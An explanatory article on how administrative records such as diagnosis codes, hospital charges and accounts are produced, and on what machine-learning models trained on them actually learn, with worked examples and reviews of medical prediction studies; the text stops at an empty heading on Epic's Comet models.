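# What models learn from administrative records instead of the activity they describe

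## How administrative records are made and what a model learns to predict

An administrative record is one that an organisation makes mainly to obtain payment, to show that it has followed a rule, or to report to an authority or a manager. Examples include insurance claims, company accounts and police arrest reports. Each describes an underlying activity, such as an illness and its care or a firm's trade, and each is produced by a recording process, the chain of decisions that determines which parts of the activity become entries. Researchers like these records because they already exist, often for whole populations, and cover people who would never volunteer for a study. *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions* (Campbell, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) lists training large language models among the current uses of such records.

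A model trained on administrative records has only the entries to learn from. If a hospital reports twice as many cases of a disease as it did last year, more of its patients may have the disease, or the insurer may have started to pay more for that diagnosis. The numbers can look the same in both cases, so what a model can learn depends a good deal on how the entries were made.

### From a hospital visit to a claim

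*Measuring Diagnoses* (O'Malley, Cook and colleagues, 2005) traces the records made during an American hospital stay, from the patient's arrival to the bill. Suppose a woman arrives because her arm went numb for ten minutes. Early on, an admission clerk writes down the admitting diagnosis for the insurer, who wants to know it before agreeing to cover the stay. The admitting doctor writes for the colleagues who will treat her, and can record only what she mentions and what the examination finds. The patient may report a headache but not mention her dizziness.

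The likely diagnosis here is a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to part of the brain. When O'Malley and colleagues wrote, no blood test or scan could confirm one, so doctors had to rely on their judgement. They cite studies in which clinicians agreed on the diagnosis only 57% of the time. Some of the uncertainty in the final code therefore comes from the diagnosis, before the record is coded.

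Over the next days doctors and nurses build up the chart, the clinical record of notes, test results, images and orders, which they write for each other. What goes into it depends on what somebody decided to measure. *Possible Sources of Bias in Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data Use* (Verheij, Curcin and colleagues, 2018) describes how British payment rules in general practice encouraged blood pressure readings for the whole population, while Dutch rules encouraged them only for patients with chronic conditions such as diabetes. A missing reading therefore means different things in the two countries, and an analyst who averages across both will get a meaningless result. Doctors also leave out things they did observe. They may hesitate to note heavy drinking if other professionals will see the record, or to enter a diagnosis they are unsure of. Verheij and colleagues drew these mechanisms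 from their own experience as doctors and data users, and they acknowledge that the size of most of the effects is unknown.

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) took 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia and counted the days in the previous year on which each had a laboratory result or a medication order. Patients whom the anaesthetist had judged sickest had about five times as many days with laboratory results as those judged healthiest, and nearly seven times as many with medication orders, after adjustment for age, diagnosis, procedure and several other factors. The quantity of entries therefore carries information about health, and a researcher who keeps only patients with plenty of data will end up with a sicker sample than the population.

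When the woman goes home, her doctor writes a discharge summary that lists her diagnoses in words. A coder, who has usually never met her, reads the chart and translates the diagnoses into codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the standard catalogue. The coder gives the principal code to the condition that investigation showed to be the main reason for the admission. Other conditions get a code if they needed evaluation, treatment, extra nursing or a longer stay. An old illness that nobody attended to during the stay can go uncoded.

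A doctor's choice of words can change the code assigned to a diagnosis. O'Malley and colleagues give the example of a stroke that one doctor describes as an intracerebral haemorrhage and another calls a cerebrovascular accident. Both terms are technically correct, but they lead to different codes under the ninth edition of the ICD. Coders also vary. O'Malley and colleagues cite a 1985 study of 471 records in which eleven experienced coders, who knew that someone would check their work, differed in at least one field on more than half of the records. *Why is the data quality of hospital morbidity so heterogeneous?* reports a survey of Portuguese coders in which 58% believed that health professionals do not realise how much coding depends on what they write.

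In some places clinicians pick the code themselves, which removes a step, but the code can still be inaccurate. *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes* covers four public emergency departments in Tasmania where clinicians do this. Reviewers judged 66.8% of the codes accurate and only 4.3% plainly incorrect, but they agreed with each other on accuracy only 69.3% of the time.

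In the American hospital, a program called a grouper sorts the codes into a diagnosis-related group, which sets the payment. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, has paid for hospital stays this way since 1983. The price can also depend on the secondary diagnoses. *A retrospective analysis using comorbidity detecting algorithmic software* describes up to three tiers within a group, with serious accompanying conditions justifying the higher ones. This gives a hospital a reason to look for such conditions in the chart, and sometimes to upcode, which means recording a more severe or better-paid code than the facts support.

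The billing department then sends the insurer a claim, a request for payment that lists the coded diagnoses and the services. The notes and the scan usually stay in the hospital, so the insurer doesn't learn that the numbness lasted ten minutes or that the doctor was unsure what caused it. The coding has also ranked the woman's conditions and may have made the diagnosis look more certain than it originally was.

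Diagnosis codes cause two particular problems for anyone training a model on them. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* points out that coders usually assign the codes after discharge, and the codes do not show when a doctor reached the diagnosis. A code may also stand for a condition that doctors considered and then ruled out. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Research Suggests Use of Billing Codes to Find Diagnoses* reports that among 28,600 patients who had both a hernia code and images on file, the images showed a hernia in only 36%. Doctors may have coded the problem they were asked to look into instead of what they found.

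### From a sale to published accounts

Commercial records go through a similar process. Suppose a manufacturer delivers $50,000 worth of pumps to a farm supplier on 28 December. The supplier has sixty days to pay and may return any pumps it does not sell. A warehouse worker fills in a delivery note for the customer to sign. A billing clerk writes an invoice for the customer's accounts department. A bookkeeper enters the sale in the ledger as revenue and as money owed to the firm, for its finance staff and eventually the tax authority.

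Under current US and international accounting rules, a firm records this kind of revenue when the customer gains control of the goods, whether or not the customer has paid. So if the lorry had left a week later, the same pumps would have counted towards the following year's revenue.

At the year end, the finance department adds estimates that don't appear on any delivery note. If it expects 4% of the pumps to be returned, it books $48,000 of revenue and sets aside $2,000 for refunds. It also estimates how much customers will never pay. The published accounts then combine the sale with thousands of others in a single line for revenue. Shareholders and lenders can't tell from that line who bought the pumps, whether a salesman pressed for the order before the year end, or whether any farmer wanted a pump.

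Outside auditors test a sample of the entries and keep working papers on what they did, which are also administrative records. Trace (2002), in *What is Recorded is Never Simply 'What Happened'*, summarises research by John Van Maanen and Brian Pentland, who compared auditors' papers with police reports. They concluded that both kinds of document generally mattered more to their organisations for the impression they would make on an outsider than for their technical content. This is an interpretation of fieldwork and is hard to quantify. Still, a recorded sale is easier to check than a diagnosis, because the cash eventually arrives or fails to arrive, and a bad estimate tends to show up in later accounts.

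### Garfinkel's clinic records

The classic argument about why such records look the way they do comes from a chapter that the American sociologist Harold Garfinkel wrote with Egon Bittner for his 1967 book *Studies in Ethnomethodology*. The chapter describes an attempt to use the files of a psychiatric outpatient clinic to study how the clinic selected its patients. Much of the information the researchers wanted was missing. Garfinkel and Bittner concluded that there were good organisational reasons for the records to be bad.

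They argued that a file can serve two different purposes. A researcher wants to use it for statistics, which requires every box to be filled in consistently for every patient. The clinic needs it to show, if anyone asks, that staff and patient dealt with each other properly, and a sparse file can do that for a reader who knows how the clinic works. According to Trace, the files seem incomplete, unclear or hard to believe to an outsider, but their form makes sense to someone who knows the routines in which people write and use them. Staff can fill the gaps from background knowledge, but an outsider cannot, and a model that has only the files apparently cannot either.

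Trace finds the same pattern in studies of the police. Albert Meehan studied a US suburb where residents and officials pressed officers not to arrest juveniles. The officers wrote fewer formal reports and relied more on small internal cards that had no room for a narrative and that outsiders would not check. Meehan observed that towns with apparently similar amounts of juvenile misbehaviour could have very different official rates of juvenile crime. Trace uses studies selected to build a theory, so they show how records can diverge from conduct, but not how often this happens.

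Fuller records may not solve this problem. In *Good organizational reasons for better medical records*, Pine and Bossen (2020) observed clinical documentation integrity specialists, a fairly new occupation whose members prompt doctors to word their notes in ways that coders can use. The specialists cared about clinical accuracy and quality measures, but money was the most prominent consideration in where they directed their limited attention. The records improved in some places but not in others. Koopman, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *When data drive health*, similarly conclude from history that what clinics write down has often depended on outside requirements, above all those of health insurers.

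If Garfinkel was right, what a record leaves out depends on the purposes of whoever keeps it. This matters for machine learning because random errors tend to average out over a large dataset, but gaps with a common cause would remain even with a million more files from the same clinic.

### What a model trained on codes estimates

Many medical models learn from past cases, each with a set of features x (age, test results, earlier diagnoses) and a label, which is the answer the model should predict. Training adjusts the model to give higher probabilities to the labels that occurred. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the predicted probability approaches the true share of people with features x who have the label. Developers who want to predict an illness but have only codes use the code as a proxy label, a recorded stand-in for what they want to predict. A medical event model needs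 no separate label. It takes a patient's sequence of diagnoses, tests, drugs and visits up to some point and predicts the next entry, then the one after that. Its target is also an entry in the record, so when it correctly predicts a blood test, it has predicted that a doctor will order one. Language models learn in the same way from text split into short pieces called tokens.

Researchers often compare models by their AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Doubling every predicted risk leaves the AUC unchanged, because it depends only on the order of the predictions. If the test data consist of codes, a positive case is anyone whose record contains the code, whether or not that person is ill.

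The gap between code and illness takes only a line of algebra. Let r(x) be the true risk that a person with features x has the illness. Let s be the sensitivity, the share of true cases that carry the code, and f the false-coding rate, the share of people without the illness who carry it anyway. A person can get the code by being ill and coded or by being well and coded, so

chance of a code = s · r(x) + f · (1 − r(x)) = f + (s − f) · r(x).

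A model trained on codes estimates this quantity rather than r(x). It predicts f instead of 0 for a person with no risk, and s instead of 1 for a person who is certainly ill.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 100 are ill, s is 60% and f is 2%. A payment change then makes the code more valuable, raising s to 80% and f to 8%.

| Per 1,000 people | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
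| Ill | 100 | 100 |
| Ill and carrying the code | 60 | 80 |
| Well and carrying the code | 18 | 72 |
| All who carry the code | 78 (7.8%) | 152 (15.2%) |
| Share of those with the code who are ill | 77% | 53% |

The coded rate has almost doubled, although nobody's health has changed. The hospital now finds more of its true cases, which is an improvement, but a code has become much weaker evidence of illness. This is mostly because of the increase in f, which is only six percentage points but applies to the 900 people who are well.

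These values are not extreme compared with those in the 280 validation studies that Campbell and colleagues reviewed, where the middle half of results ran from 44.0% to 91.4% for sensitivity and from 0.4% to 10% for the false-coding rate. The positive predictive value, in the last row of the table, is 53% after the payment change, which is below the middle half of the reviewed results (59.4% to 91.1%). The positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the illness is. With the same s and f, it would be 81% if 30% of people were ill instead of 10%.

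If s and f are the same for everyone and s is larger than f, the formula raises or lowers all the predictions without changing their order. A model trained on codes can then rank patients by illness just as well as one trained on patients' true illness status, but testing it against codes will understate its accuracy. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.90 for the illness itself and coding depends only on whether a person is ill. Tested against codes, the same model would have an AUC of about 0.79 before the payment change and 0.70 after it, because so many of the people coded as ill are well.

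But s and f are unlikely to be the same for everyone, because they shift with the doctor's wording, the coder, the insurer and the number of tests a patient has had. If the two columns of the table described two hospitals in the same year, a patient with a 12% true risk at the first would have a 9.0% chance of a code, and a patient with a 5% true risk at the second would have an 11.6% chance. A model that can tell the hospitals apart would rank the second patient as higher risk, and that ranking would be correct when tested against codes, even though the second patient's true risk is lower.

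Anyone who knows s and f can solve the formula for the true risk, but s and f cannot be worked out from the codes alone. A coded rate of 7.8% could equally come from a population where 10% are ill and the coding is as in the first column, or from one where 7.8% are ill and the coding is perfect.

People who work with such data draw three different conclusions from this. Some think a model trained on administrative records mostly learns the habits of the people and organisations that keep them, so its predictions go wrong when those habits change. Others think that enough records, of enough different kinds, reveal the underlying activity, because the activity is what entries made by different people for different reasons have in common. A third group thinks a model can learn the activity only if its developers also model the recording process, including how s and f vary between places, periods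 and payers.

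## The case that models learn the record-keeping

Health data contain the outcome a model predicts, and the facts it predicts from, because somebody decided to look for them. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, used the example of stroke to argue that this can undermine machine learning in medicine. A model trained on such data may reproduce or even magnify the mistakes of the people who shaped the records.

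### Recorded strokes

A model trained to predict stroke diagnosis codes in a hospital database partly learns who uses health care. Before the code appears, the patient must have symptoms and take them seriously enough to seek care, a doctor must suspect a stroke and order a test, and somebody must enter the diagnosis. A man who has a mild stroke at home, blames his numb hand on the way he slept and never sees a doctor will be counted in the data as having had no stroke.

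Leaving false codes aside, the chance of a recorded stroke is the true risk r(x) multiplied by the chance of each later step:

chance of a recorded stroke = r(x) · (chance of seeking care) · (chance of a test) · (chance of a code).

Each chance applies to people who have had a stroke and got through the earlier steps. The last three factors multiplied together give the sensitivity s. Suppose a woman who avoids doctors has a 3% risk of stroke. If she has one, she has a 50% chance of going to hospital, then an 80% chance of a test and a 90% chance of a code, so her chance of a recorded stroke is about 1.1%. Her neighbour has only a 2% risk of stroke but sees doctors often, and her three chances are 95%, 95% and 90%, so her chance of a recorded stroke is about 1.6%. A model trained on codes will rank the neighbour higher, and it can do so using anything in her past that shows she sees doctors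 often.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked for this effect by training a model to predict stroke from the electronic records of a large academic hospital's emergency department. An earlier stroke and a history of cardiovascular disease were among the strongest predictors, as doctors would expect. Accidental injury, an abnormal breast finding, screening for colon cancer and acute sinusitis were also among the strongest. These four are largely unrelated medically, but all of them are recorded when a person sees a doctor, often about something minor or as a precaution.

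The example is suggestive but not conclusive. A fall can be the first sign of a stroke, and a neck injury can tear an artery that supplies the brain, so accidental injury may well be biologically linked to stroke. It is harder to think of such a link for colon cancer screening. But a list of strong predictors doesn't show how much accuracy the model would lose without them. If the loss would be small, the model could still have learned mostly about strokes.

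"Moral hazard" in the title is an economics term for people using more of a service because an insurer pays for it. Suppose a hospital used the stroke model to decide whom to scan. It would offer more scans to people who already get plenty of care, find more of their strokes, and add those strokes to the training data for the next version. People who avoid doctors would appear to be at lower risk each time the model was retrained. Doctors' errors can also enter the model through its features. If doctors at a hospital tend to miss heart disease in women, the women's records will contain fewer heart diagnoses, and a model will treat those women as healthier than they are. The same two authors examined whom doctors test in a 2022 study of heart attacks.

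This argument is strongest for outcomes that are recorded only if the patient seeks care. Official registers usually list a death whether or not the person ever saw a doctor, so researchers who predict death mostly avoid this problem with the label and can concentrate on whether the features describe the patient or the people looking after the patient.

### The timing of a blood test

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year in 2005 and 2006. For each of 272 common laboratory tests, they compared how well the test's result and the timing of the doctor's order predicted whether the patient would still be alive three years after the end of that year. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week, and the time since the previous test of the same kind.

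Whether a test was ordered, regardless of its result, had a statistically significant association with survival for 233 of the 272 tests, after adjustment for age, sex and race. For 211 of these, patients with an order were more likely to die, and blood gas tests showed some of the strongest associations. For the other 22, patients with an order were more likely to survive. These included cholesterol tests and the prostate test PSA, which doctors at the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

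Agniel and colleagues were then able to compare timing with results for 210 of the tests, using pairs of consecutive tests where patients had them. For 36 of the 210, neither the timing nor the result improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. For 118 of the other 174 (68%), timing predicted survival better than the result did. The interval between two tests was the best single predictor for 76 of the 210 tests, and the result's value was best for 56. When the researchers predicted readmission within 30 days instead of survival, timing was the better predictor for 56 of 70 tests.

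The white blood cell count, which doctors often use to look for infection, shows how this can happen. Patients with a normal count from a test at 4 am had a three-year survival rate of 85.4%. Patients tested at 4 pm did better even if their count was abnormal, with survival of 93.0% for a low count and 91.4% for a high one. The time since the previous test made an even larger difference, because a doctor who repeats a blood test within hours usually has a reason to worry. Survival was 78.9% for patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous test, and 97.4% for patients with an abnormally low count at least a year after theirs.

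These comparisons probably overstate the value of timing relative to results. Agniel and colleagues kept their models simple, with one kind of test at a time, to isolate the two sources of information. A model for real use would use dozens of results together. Each result can add something new about the body, whereas doctors often order tests in batches, so the times of twenty tests may carry little more information than the time of one. Even in the simple models, the results usually helped. For 127 of the 210 tests, timing and result together predicted better than either alone, and for another 26 the result alone was best.

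It is also unclear what the hour of a test measures. Kervezee, Dashti and colleagues (2024), in *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, point out that hospital laboratories typically take samples in the early morning, so a 4 am test may mean only that the patient was in a hospital bed. When Agniel and colleagues allowed for the clinical setting, it explained some, but not all, of the association between the hour and survival. Biology may explain another part, because many of the quantities laboratories measure rise and fall over the day. Kervezee and colleagues say the difficulty arises because health records document what happened and when, but not why.

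The three Boston researchers believe that an order for a blood count at 4 am reflects the doctor's experience, the patient's main complaint and the physical examination, most of which no other coded entry captures. None of them concluded that timing is noise to be removed. Their view is a serious reply to the claim that models merely learn record-keeping. A doctor's worry usually has a cause in the patient, so a model that detects the worry from the timing of an order has indirectly learned something about the illness.

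This second-hand knowledge is reliable only while doctors and nurses keep the same recording habits, which can change even when patients' health does not. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), a study of bloodstream infections at the university hospital in Leuven, found that the absence of an entry can be a useful predictor. But it warns that an informative pattern could stop being informative if managers began to judge nurses on whether they tick a box for routine patient checks.

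### Predicting from the hospital's charges

A more drastic test is to see how well a model does without the measurements. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, did this with 42.9 million admissions of more than one day to 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. They used charges, the itemised entries for tests, drugs and procedures that a hospital uses to prepare its bills. One heart-attack patient's first day, for example, included an electrocardiogram, aspirin, the blood thinner heparin and two tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The charges recorded that the hospital had tested for troponin, but not how much the laboratory found.

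Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues call such entries clinician-initiated data, because they result from a doctor's decision to do something. The category excludes laboratory results and other direct measurements of the body, but includes the decision to order an unusual test. Some charges are routine and involve no particular judgement about the patient. The researchers could not tell which, but a model can partly infer this from how often each charge appears across the population.

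One study gave a neural network the charges from each patient's first calendar day in hospital, along with demographic details and facts about the admission, such as whether it was an emergency. It compared the network's AUCs with the best published AUCs from a 2018 model by Rajkomar and colleagues, which had access to full electronic records, including notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

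| Outcome | AUC, first-day charges | AUC, full records | Wrongly ordered pairs per 100, charges / full records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 | 11 / 5 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 | 29 / 23 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 | 18 / 14 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues concluded that models with this level of performance may be basing their predictions on what clinicians already suspect. For example, a doctor who suspects a heart attack after examining a patient with chest pain orders a troponin test. The model learns that patients with a troponin order are more likely to be having a heart attack, and that heart-attack patients are more likely to die. Its prediction may be accurate, but it relies on a suspicion the doctor already had.

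Such a model could mislead the doctor. If the troponin test comes back normal and the doctor rules out a heart attack, a model that relies on the test order will still rate the patient as high-risk until the doctor's next actions enter the record. The doctor may then order more tests to find the reason for the warning, and those extra orders would make new patients' records differ from the ones the model was trained on. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues therefore propose their AUCs as a minimum. A developer whose model is meant to guide decisions about individual patients should have to beat them and show that the improvement comes from something other than the clinicians' own actions.

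The two models' AUCs for death differ by only 0.06, but when ranking a patient who died against one who survived, the charges model makes more than twice as many mistakes, 11 in 100 instead of 5. The ratio is much smaller for readmission. The full records seem to contain a good deal of information about the risk of dying that the charges lack. This may well include measurements of the body, but it could also include doctors' notes, which contain clinicians' judgements, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to physiology.

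The comparison is also imperfect because the published benchmark came from other hospitals. It covered 216,221 patients at two hospitals, with a model tuned to each, whereas the charges model had to work across 973. The benchmark also used the first 24 hours of data. The charges data stopped at midnight, so a patient who arrived at 11.30 pm contributed only half an hour. These differences put the charges model at a disadvantage, and it might have come closer on equal terms. But it had far more patients to learn from, and the two groups of patients may not have been equally hard to predict. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a direct comparison was impossible.

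Charges alone predict death well, but this doesn't show that a model with full records relies on them. For example, a person's age can be estimated fairly well from their retirement date, but a model that has their date of birth doesn't need the retirement date. Similarly, a rising blood lactate level and the doctor's response to it may support much the same prediction. To find out which one a model uses, researchers have to give it both and then change one.

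Some of the accuracy also came from information available before the doctors had done much. Models with only demographic details and facts about the admission captured most of the signal in the benchmark on all three outcomes. An 85-year-old who arrives as an emergency is at greater risk than a 30-year-old with a planned admission, and recognizing this doesn't require a doctor's intuition. Some of the admission facts, such as the specialty of the admitting doctor, do reflect earlier decisions by clinicians, but age does not.

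Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues trained one model on all kinds of admission and another only on heart-attack patients, then tested both on heart-attack patients from 2018. The specialised model did better, although it was trained on far fewer cases. The researchers suggest that the same action can mean different things in different patients. A model trained on all admissions therefore has to infer the diagnosis before it can interpret the action. Among patients with the same diagnosis, doctors follow an established course of treatment, and a departure from it may signal that something is wrong.

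This fits the idea that the model's signal came through doctors' decisions, but it has a more ordinary explanation. The network was small by current standards and had little tuning. A small network covering every condition in a hospital may do worse on any one of them, even if all its inputs are physiological. A larger model might learn to interpret a heparin charge using the other charges, which could shrink or eliminate the advantage of specialising.

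Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues still see uses for these models. A hospital can use its doctors' collective judgement, as inferred from the charges, to estimate how many very sick patients it has and how many nurses it will need. The researchers also suggest comparing a model of clinicians' actions with one that reads scans directly. If the doctors treat a patient as low-risk but the scan-reading model finds signs of a blood clot in the lung, either the doctors or the model has probably missed something, and the case deserves another look.

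### Measurement patterns in current models

Recent studies confirm that a missing measurement can be informative. In *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026), all 707 patients from a hospital system in North Carolina had a blood pressure reading, but more than 99% had no result for three specialised tests, including one for the inflammation marker CRP. Doctors order these tests only when they see a need, so having a result, whatever its value, distinguishes a patient from the others.

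*Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) looks at 678 patients, of whom 147 had severe trauma. Records of mental state and of low blood oxygen were missing more often for the severe cases. The most accurate method overall was to fit a separate model for each combination of missing and available values, which suggests that the combination helps to predict severity. When a combination was rare, this method did worse than filling in the missing values, probably because the model for that combination had too few patients to learn from.

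These results show that measurement patterns predict outcomes in the place where the data come from. In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) tested whether they also predict outcomes elsewhere, by adding information in stages to a model that predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours in intensive care. The simplest of the three main versions mostly used the latest value of each measurement. The next added how the values changed over time, such as whether blood pressure was falling. The third added when and how often staff had taken the measurements. Pike trained all three on 7,762 patients from a single institution and tested them on later patients there and on patients from 204 other hospitals.

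| Information in the model | AUC, same institution, later years | AUC, 204 other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| With the course of the values | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| With the timing and frequency of measurement | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Data on how the values changed over time improved predictions by a similar amount in both settings. Measurement patterns helped a little at the original institution and gave no clear benefit at the others. When Pike gave each hospital equal weight, the model with measurement patterns did slightly worse than the model without them. Pike also cites two other studies from 2026 with similar findings. In one, measurement patterns made models that predict death from sepsis transfer less well between databases. In the other, they added little to the prediction of acute kidney injury once the model had data on how the values changed.

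Pike also tested the reverse direction, training models on patients from many hospitals. These models did benefit from measurement patterns, both at hospitals they had not seen and at the single institution. The benefit remained when Pike cut the training set to 7,762 patients, so the size of the data cannot explain it. A plausible reason is that a model trained at one hospital learns that hospital's routines, while a model trained at many has to rely on what frequent testing means at most of them. But the two databases also differ in other ways, including their patients, and Pike could not separate the effects of those differences from the effect of varied measurement habits.

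In a further experiment, Pike removed measurements from the records at random. When only a quarter were left, the model that used measurement patterns became less accurate than the one that didn't. Retraining it on similarly thinned records restored its lead but made it less accurate on complete ones. This comes close to directly demonstrating the sceptics' claim, since the predictions got worse purely because the recording had changed. However, real staff who measured less would presumably skip the patients who worried them least, rather than skipping measurements at random.

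Pike's findings do not contradict those of Agniel and colleagues, who compared timing and results as competing predictors. Pike added the patterns last, after the model already had the values, so anything that both could predict was credited to the values. Together, the studies suggest that timing carries a lot of information about survival, but that a good set of measurements already provides most of it.

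Even when a model receives laboratory values, part of its accuracy may come from doctors' decisions to order the tests. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, on 2.8 million laboratory measurements from 3,905 patients with multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer. The model predicted which complications would newly appear in a patient's record within two years. If a doctor suspects kidney disease and orders blood tests to confirm it, the model may appear to predict a diagnosis that the doctor is already making.

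To test whether the model relied on blood tests that doctors ordered because they already suspected a complication, Lübberstedt and colleagues excluded every complication recorded within 90 days of the last blood test given to the model. The AUC for death stayed at 0.70. For the seven groups of diagnoses it fell by between 0.03 and 0.06, and type 2 diabetes ended up lowest, at 0.59, which is not far above guessing. Some of the fall may have another cause, because an illness that is about to appear is also easier to detect in the blood. Most of the signal survived, so the predictions don't depend mainly on such tests. But the model still learned from diagnosis codes, so complications that nobody coded were treated as if they hadn't happened.

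The older findings therefore hold only in part for current models that receive detailed measurements. Timing and missing entries still predict outcomes, but they add little once a model has the measured values over time, and what they add may not carry over to another hospital. Medical event models are more likely to learn the record-keeping because many of them train mainly on sequences of diagnoses, drugs and visits, which are closer to the charges that Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues used than to Pike's intensive-care measurements. The predictions of Delphi-2M, one of the best known of these models, depend partly on which source supplied a patient's data. The most direct test would be to train such a model twice on the same patients, once with only clinicians' actions and once with the measurements as well, and compare the two at hospitals where doctors order tests differently.

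## The case that enough records reveal the activity

Even a poor record can be a good guide to who is ill. A diagnosis code that misses half of cases still appears more often in people with the disease than in people without it, and a model may need only that difference to rank patients correctly by their likelihood of having it. A patient's history also contains many entries besides the code. Some users of a model are also interested in the record itself rather than the illness.

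### When codes rank patients correctly

Take two patients, A and B, with the same sensitivity s and the same false-coding rate f. Each one's chance of a code is f + (s − f) times the true risk r. Subtracting one from the other removes the first f:

A's chance of a code − B's chance of a code = (s − f) · (r of A − r of B).

Suppose every patient with a condition has probability s of receiving its code, and every patient without it has probability f. If s is larger than f, patients with a higher true risk are also more likely to receive the code. A model trained on codes can therefore rank patients correctly even though its probabilities are wrong. With s at 60% and f at 2%, true risks of 20% and 10% become 13.6% and 7.8%. A clinic offering a hundred free appointments to the patients at highest risk would choose the same people using either set of probabilities.

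The condition can be slightly weaker. Doctors presumably miss severe cases less often than mild ones, so s may rise with the true risk. As long as f stays constant, this widens the gaps between patients without changing their order.

The ranking can fail, as it did with the two hospitals earlier, when s and f differ between patients for reasons unrelated to illness. Suppose a patient with a 20% risk attends a clinic that codes sparingly, with s at 40% and f at 1%. Another patient, with a 12% risk, attends a hospital that codes energetically, with s at 80% and f at 8%. Their chances of a code are

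first patient: 0.40 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.80 = 8.8%

second patient: 0.80 × 0.12 + 0.08 × 0.88 = 16.6%.

The order has reversed. Anyone at the second hospital with a true risk above about 1.1% would outrank the clinic's patient with a 20% risk. Making only one of the two rates equal wouldn't correct the order. The second patient would still have a 10.5% chance of a code if both places had an f of 1%, and an 11.8% chance if both had an s of 40%.

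Ten times as many records from the same two places would only make the estimates of 8.8% and 16.6% more precise. But the ranking within each place is still correct, so the damage depends on whether anyone compares patients across places and whether the model's inputs reveal where each patient was treated. A model that couldn't distinguish the two places would apply the same average s and f to everyone, and might rank the patients correctly.

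### Several entries about one illness

The records of a person with diabetes usually contain more than a diagnosis code. They may include prescriptions, eye checks, return visits and results for HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over roughly three months. Different people make these entries for different reasons, so one entry can expose a mistake in another.

In the earlier group of 1,000 people, before the payment change, 60 ill people and 18 well people had the code, so 77% of those with it were ill. If half of the ill people and 1% of the well people also take a certain drug, whether or not they have the code, then about 30 ill people have both the code and the drug in their records, compared with an average of fewer than one well person. Someone with both entries is therefore almost certainly ill.

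This works because the errors are independent. If the same mistaken doctor both enters the code and writes the prescription, the errors are no longer independent. Suppose that half of the 18 wrongly coded people also take the drug. Then 30 ill people and 9 well people have both entries, and the share who are ill is back at 77%, the same as with the code alone.

Repeated codes seem closer to the second case. In *DT-Transformer*, Zhu, Weckstein and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 57.1 million diagnoses from 1.7 million patients of Mass General Brigham, a network of 11 hospitals and many clinics. Their main version kept only the first record of each disease. A second version that also included the repeats had an AUC 0.014 lower for the next new diagnosis and 0.020 lower at one year. In a test on diagnoses from 2024, the difference was negligible. Zhu and colleagues think most of the repeats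 came from staff documenting the same episode of care again.

Entries of different kinds are more likely to correct one another. *Pretrained Medical Representations for the Practical Screening of Drug Repositioning Candidates* (2026) describes a claims model designed around this idea. One part processes diagnoses, another processes procedures and prescriptions, and a later stage uses each set to adjust the other.

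A model given all these entries might simply count them, since sick people have more. Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction*. They compared a model trained on about 1.3 million patients at NYU Langone Health in New York with simple models given only facts such as age, sex, and the number of past visits and codes. In predicting a first record of heart failure within two years among people aged 45 and over, their model had an AUC of 0.810 and the best simple model had 0.739. The content of the entries clearly added something, but the simple model achieved about three quarters of the full model's improvement over guessing.

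Another limitation of extra entries is that they improve the inputs without changing the label. A model with richer inputs can distinguish patients' true risks more finely, but if its target is a code, it will still predict the chance that the code is recorded. To avoid this, its developers need to use it to predict something else, such as a laboratory result or a death. Medical event models can do this because they learn to predict every kind of entry.

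### When the record is the right target

For some purposes, predicting the records is enough. An insurer that must pay a claim for each coded diagnosis should budget for a 16.6% chance of a claim from the second patient in the example and an 8.8% chance from the first, because it will have to pay whether or not the patient is really ill.

*Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) covers this kind of use, including pricing and reserving (setting money aside for unsettled claims). In property insurance, for example, a model could learn to describe a building's surroundings from images, and the insurer could then use its own limited claims data to estimate how those surroundings relate to losses. Even here, an entry can lag behind events, and the paper suggests that a language model could detect a change in a claim before the adjuster's recorded estimate reflects it.

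Health spending is a similar case. *Foundation Models to Unlock Real-World Evidence from Nationwide Medical Claims* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes ReClaim, a model built from 43.8 billion entries in American insurance claims. Its forecasts of each person's total payments in the following year accounted for 37% of the variation between people, compared with 28% for LightGBM, a standard method based on decision trees. A hospital deciding how many nurses to hire can likewise use a forecast of visits without knowing whether every visit was necessary.

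Even the right target can change. If an insurer starts paying for a new kind of visit, last year's claims will be a poor guide to next year's. A spending forecast also becomes a proxy for need again when someone uses it to decide who needs care, because a sick person who avoids doctors costs very little.

### Epic's Comet models

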